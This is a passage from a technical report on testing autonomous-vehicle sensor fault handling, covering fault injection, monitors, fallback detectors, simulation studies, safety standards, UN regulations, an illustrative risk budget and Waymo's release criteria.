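The order of the tests matters because each one supplies figures for the later ones. For example, engineers can't choose a realistic speed for testing the switch to the fallback detector until they know how far away it can detect pedestrians.

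| Test, in order | What to record |
|---|---|
| Inject every fault in the failure table | Whether the data change as the table predicts |
| Run the sensor-health monitor on faulty and fault-free data | Share of faults detected, delay, false alarms per hour |
| Run the fallback detector by itself | Hits, misses and false alarms by class, distance and light |
| Inject faults while the complete system drives in traffic | Collisions, closest approach, where the car stops |
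| Keep the sensors healthy and inject errors into the detector's output | The same, and whether any detector check raised an alarm |

### Injecting faults and timing the monitor

Fault injection means deliberately creating a fault to see how the system responds. Engineers can unplug a lidar or smear mud on its window. They can also alter the data in software, which is easier to repeat and can simulate faults that are hard to produce by hand, such as the loss of every second beam.

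The test result depends on where in the pipeline the software alters the data. If engineers simulate a frozen lidar by resending complete messages, the old timestamps trigger a basic check, so the test doesn't cover the harder case of repeated scans with fresh timestamps.

Simulated faults can also contain clues that real ones lack. The toolkit from Possenti and colleagues simulates lidar faults by removing echoes, weakening them, adding false points or shifting the whole point cloud. It leaves the beam number and time of each false point undefined so that researchers can identify those points later. A learned monitor might detect the undefined values instead of the fault. Engineers should fill in realistic values before measuring the monitor's detection rate.

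If the monitor detects all of 300 injected faults, its true miss rate is probably below 1%. Supporting a claim of 99.9% detection takes about 3,000 injections without a miss. The injected faults have to be varied examples of the same kind of fault, because unplugging cables doesn't test how well the monitor detects mud on a sensor.

An average detection delay can hide a few slow detections. If the monitor detects 297 faults in 0.15 seconds each and another three in 5 seconds each, the average is only about 0.2 seconds. *AVFI* (2019), which describes an early fault injector for driving software, measures the time from a fault to the first traffic violation. If a blocked lidar causes the car to cross a lane line after two seconds, an alarm after five seconds counts as a detection but comes too late to prevent the violation.

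### Testing the fallback and the switch

To test the fallback detector by itself, engineers remove the failed sensor's data from recordings and count hits and misses at the threshold the car will use. Public test sets such as nuScenes-R and nuScenes-C are enough for a first comparison, but the final counts should come from the car's own sensors, including at night. If the fallback finds 290 of 300 different pedestrians at 20 metres, its true miss rate there is probably between 2% and 6%, a range wide enough to affect the speed limit.

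How well the switch to the fallback detector works depends heavily on when the fault occurs. The car has time to slow to 30 km/h if its lidar fails five seconds before a pedestrian steps out, but not if it fails as they step out. Engineers can replay the same scene and inject the fault 0.1 seconds later each time, which takes 51 runs to cover five seconds. They should also test a fault that comes and goes, a second fault while the car is pulling over, and a lost connection to remote staff.

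A run without a collision is not necessarily a pass. The car may have stopped in the middle of a junction.

### Autoware with failed sensors

*Simulating the effects of sensor failures on autonomous vehicles* (Matos, 2025) tested Autoware, an open-source driving program, in the CARLA simulator. The car drove one urban route with a stop sign, a right turn, a pedestrian crossing and a junction where it had to give way. At one of five points on the route, a fault injector either cut off a sensor's data or added severe noise to it, and the fault lasted until the end of the run.

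Severe noise displaced each lidar point by 2% to 10% of its distance from the sensor, or 0.4 to 2 metres for a point 20 metres away. Before the fault tests, Matos ran the route 25 times with normal noise. Autoware completed all 25 runs, so the injector itself was not causing failures.

Each cell in the table covers five fault runs, one for each point on the route. A timeout means the car did not finish within three minutes but also did not hit anything or leave its lane.

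| Sensor | No data | Severe noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 5 collisions | 5 timeouts |
| Gyroscope (rate of turning) | 5 completed | 3 collisions, 1 lane departure, 1 timeout |
| Accelerometer | 5 completed | 5 completed |
| Orientation estimate | 5 completed | 5 completed |
| Satellite positioning | 5 completed | 5 completed |

In total, 35 of the 50 runs ended normally. When the lidar stopped sending data, the car kept driving until it hit a vehicle or a pedestrian, even though a complete loss of data is the easiest fault to detect and a simple timer would have caught it. Noisy lidar data stopped the car every time, perhaps because the scattered points looked like obstacles. With the gyroscope, by contrast, wrong data did far more harm than no data.

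Autoware relied on the lidar both to find obstacles and to locate itself on the map. The camera did not work in the version that Matos used, so the car had no other source of obstacle positions. Matos did not test any added fault detection or fallback, so the study shows what can happen without the arrangement. An engineer could repeat the 50 runs with a monitor and a fallback detector installed and compare the results.

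With only five runs per cell, five completed runs without satellite positioning are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%. Matos notes that satellite positioning may matter more on an open motorway, where the lidar has fewer landmarks to match with the map. When he repeated the noisy gyroscope test 25 times, 15 runs ended in collisions, 6 in lane departures and 4 in timeouts, so a single run in each situation is not enough.

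Matos counts a timeout as a safe failure. That is reasonable for comparing sensors, but an assessor would also need to know where the car stopped and what was behind it.

The study left out late data, which can also cause crashes. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), delaying the lidar data by five frames moved the detector's boxes towards where objects had been earlier, and the detector missed some objects. In a separate simulation, late but otherwise valid lidar data made Autoware's estimate of the car's position wrong, and the car hit the kerb.

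### Injecting errors into the detector's output

In the last test, the sensors work normally and the engineers alter the detector's output. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues did this in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) for a simulated car crossing a junction without traffic lights. They altered the list of detected vehicles just before it reached the planner, so the method works with any detector.

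In a comparison of 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with them, the errors roughly tripled the odds of a collision and reduced the average closest distance to another vehicle from 8.6 to 7.0 metres.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision compared with normal runs |
|---|---|
| Missed detection | 5.2 times |
| Blind region in the car's view | 4.9 times |
| Drift in direction | 2.5 times |
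| False object | 2.2 times |
| Late data | 1.8 times |
| Drift in position along a line | 1.5 times, not statistically significant |

Only about 1% of normal runs ended in a collision, and missed detections raised this to roughly 5% or 6%. These figures combine brief and permanent errors. The result for false objects suggests that they can do more than cause the needless braking engineers might expect. This planner timed its arrival to fit a gap in the traffic, so a vehicle that did not exist could have made it choose a worse gap.

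The planner was deliberately simple and the study used only one junction, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. The six errors also did not include wrong classes. Engineers can test the effect of a wrong class by changing an object's label without changing its position. In the earlier example, they could label the person with the wheelbarrow as a bicycle for half a second, then one second, two seconds and so on, until the car no longer stops in time. They can then use road recordings to measure how often the detector keeps a wrong label for that long.

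The sensor-health monitor should raise no alarm in any of these runs. If the car slows down anyway, the assessor should find out which detector check responded and whether it would also respond to a real error. For example, an injected miss deletes the object from the output but leaves traces of the object in the network's internal features, so a check that uses those features may perform better in the test than on the road.

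### What simulation cannot show

A simulation can show what happens after a fault or an error, but not how often either will occur on the road. It also contains only the situations that someone thought to include.

Simulated faults are often too simple. Matos used random noise centred on the true value, but notes that rain, fog and snow cause stray points and missing echoes in lidar data. Simulation may also hide the effect of processing delays, because pedestrians on a real road keep moving while an overloaded computer finishes its calculations. Matos ran the CARLA simulator in synchronous mode, in which simulated time can pause until the software finishes.

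Engineers therefore need to repeat a sample of the runs on a test track, unplugging real cables and putting real dirt on the windows, and compare the delays and stopping distances with the simulated ones. They can also count false alarms by running the monitor and the fallback detector on ordinary trips without letting them control the car.

Road driving alone can't measure the rarest risks before launch. To show with 95% confidence that harmful detector errors occur less than once in 100,000 hours, a fleet would have to drive about 300,000 hours without such an error. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day would need 300 days, and a major software update could make much of that evidence out of date.

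### What the safety standards require

ISO 26262 covers component faults, such as a loose lidar connector, while ISO 21448 covers problems that arise when no component is broken, such as fog, glare or the system misreading a person in clean data.

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. The rating determines how rigorous the development has to be. In a driverless car, nobody on board can be counted on to take control. The standard also uses a fault-tolerant time interval, which is the time between a fault and the resulting hazard if no safety mechanism acts. The monitor must detect the fault and the car must respond within that interval. *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation* (2025), the peer-reviewed version of the Autoware study, argues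 that complying with such standards requires both a sound design and practical tests of how the system responds to failed components.

Under ISO 21448, engineers look for the conditions that trigger a performance insufficiency, test the known ones, and argue that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. The last step is the hardest because nobody can list the unknown conditions.

The other three documents are broader or more specialised. UL 4600 covers the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the whole product is acceptably safe. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components, including their training data and the errors that remain after training. ISO/TS 5083 covers the design and testing of a complete automated driving system.

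| Standard and edition | Would a good sensor fallback be enough? |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | For sensor faults, largely yes, if the monitor and switch are themselves reliable; other electronics need their own measures |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Only for fog, glare and similar conditions that the monitor detects |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | No, it supports one part of the safety case |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | No, the learned detector's own errors remain |
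| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | No, it covers the response to failures but not the rest of the driving task |

An assessor should check that these editions are still current. It also helps to ask which standard each test result supports.

### The United Nations rules

A UN forum on vehicle standards adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions because countries approve vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve each vehicle type and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries that write the rules into their own law, including the United States and China.

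Regulation No. 185 takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object. A treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives them six months to do so. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which was too early for this regulation.

Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They also need an audited safety management system, credible test environments and continued monitoring after launch. The drafts rely more on these requirements than on fixed tests with a pass mark, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise describes a safety-case approach without a single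 performance figure. This approach suits a technology that differs so much between companies, but it leaves much to the judgement of whoever reviews the safety case.

According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the draft guidance for the rules covers performance in nominal, critical and failure situations. A sensor fallback mainly helps in failure situations, but a detector that misreads a pedestrian in clear weather can cause a crash in nominal or critical ones.

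GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists two late proposals for the global version that bear on the tests described here. One would have manufacturers document the limits of each simulation tool. The other would have them describe how the system responds to failures, including fallback operation, redundancy and the use of different kinds of system.

In the United States, NHTSA asked for public comment on the draft global version in its *Notice and Request for Comment*. The agency is also updating its own voluntary guidance for automated driving and opened a docket for comments on 31 July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

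### A risk budget

A risk budget adds up the harm expected from each cause, so engineers can see where an improvement would help most. The figures in this one are invented.

Suppose sensor faults occur once in 1,000 hours and the monitor catches 99% of them. One in 10 uncaught faults does harm, and so does one in 10,000 caught faults, because the fallback is not perfect. Harmful detector errors with healthy sensors occur once in 100,000 hours. In a million hours, the fleet then has:

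- 1,000 sensor faults, of which 10 are uncaught and cause 1 harmful event
- 990 caught faults, which cause about 0.1 harmful events
- 10 harmful detector errors

The total is about 11.1 harmful events. Raising the share of faults caught from 99% to 99.9% reduces the harmful events from uncaught faults from 1 to 0.1, which cuts the total by about 8%, to 10.2. Even a perfect monitor would cut the total by only 9%. Halving the harmful detector errors, through better training or a detector check, would cut it by 45%.

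In general, if f is the rate of sensor faults, c the share caught, u the chance that an uncaught fault does harm, k the same chance for a caught fault, and d the rate of harmful detector errors, then

risk = f × [(1 − c) × u + c × k] + d.

The table changes one input at a time. The rates are harmful events per million hours.

| Change | From sensor faults | From detector errors | Total | Cut from catching 99.9% instead of 99% |
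|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 10 | 11.1 | 8% |
| A sensor fault every 50 hours | 22.0 | 10 | 32.0 | 56% |
| Every uncaught fault does harm | 10.1 | 10 | 20.1 | 45% |
| 1 in 100 caught faults does harm | 10.9 | 10 | 20.9 | 4% |
| A harmful detector error every 10 million hours | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 75% |

With the other inputs unchanged, sensor faults do more harm than detector errors if they occur more than about once every 110 hours. Faults could be that frequent in a snowy region if the count includes blocked sensor windows and lenses. Sensor faults also do more harm than detector errors when the detector is extremely good. The row that assumes every uncaught fault does harm is plausible, since all five of Matos's runs without lidar data ended in a collision.

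In the row with a weak fallback, 1 in 100 caught faults does harm, so nearly all the harm from sensor faults comes from faults that the monitor has already caught. A better monitor would barely reduce this harm, so the engineers should improve the fallback detector or lower the speed limit.

The budget leaves out the risk from needless slowing and stopping. In the earlier alarm example, moving from the middle to the sensitive setting raised the detection rate from 99% to 99.9% but also raised false alarms from 0.06 to 0.6 an hour. If those rates apply here, the fleet has 0.9 fewer harmful events and 540,000 more false alarms in a million hours. The change makes the fleet less safe if more than about one in 600,000 of the added false alarms causes harm, such as a rear-end collision.

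The inputs are also uncertain, and the rate of harmful detector errors is usually the least certain. If that rate is somewhere between 3 and 30 per million hours, the benefit of the better monitor ranges from about 22% at the lowest rate to 3% at the highest. An assessor should ask for such a range rather than a single total.

### Waymo's acceptance criteria

Waymo's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria the company uses to decide whether a new version of its system is ready. They cover system safety, cybersecurity, verification, collision avoidance, predicted collision rates, impeded progress, traffic rules, vulnerable road users, high-severity risks, the worst plausible outcome of software bugs, risk management, and monitoring in service.

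Several safety criteria apply to sensor fallback and detector errors. The system-safety criterion covers both malfunctions and functional insufficiencies, so it should include a broken lidar as well as a detector that misreads a pedestrian. Engineers estimate how likely each cause is and how severe the harm could plausibly be, then add safeguards where the risk exceeds a target.

Waymo's collision-avoidance tests present the system with conflicts created by other road users and compare its performance with a reference, such as a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. To predict collision rates, Waymo combines real and simulated collisions and near misses from testing and past operation, then compares the predicted rates with those of human drivers. The impeded-progress criterion matters for a fallback that ends in a stop because it covers improper stops and stranded cars,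 including the delay they cause to others.

Each method has an owner, who reports to a steering committee of senior leaders. The committee makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board can also approve a release with limits on mileage, location or weather. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although Favarò and colleagues write that a single event has blocked a deployment before.

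Waymo also writes that it is not currently possible to add up all the risks of such a complex system in one figure, so it combines the results by judgement. This is a fair objection to relying on a risk budget like the one above, which is better for comparing improvements than for deciding whether a car is safe enough. But outsiders can check a sum more easily than a committee's judgement.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* claims that no other company in the field had shared this much detail about its safety processes, but the paper leaves out the targets. A reader can learn that Waymo has a target for stranded cars, but not what it is or whether a release met it. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first settle which measures to use and then agree on minimum benchmarks. A team separate from the owners of the methods writes the safety case, and another reviewer checks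 for bias, but all of them work inside the company.

Outsiders can compare published crash rates with those of human drivers, read recall reports, and see whether a known problem recurs after a fix. They cannot check which sensor faults Waymo injected, how many its monitors detected and how quickly, or how many pedestrians its fallback perception misses. A regulator can demand such figures, as NHTSA did from Tesla, but may have to keep them confidential.

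Crash rates are a poor substitute for those figures because they combine every cause. In the invented budget, the better monitor reduces harmful events from 11.1 to 10.2 per million hours. To distinguish that change from chance, an outsider would need roughly 100 million hours of driving both before and after it, with more than a thousand harmful events in each period.
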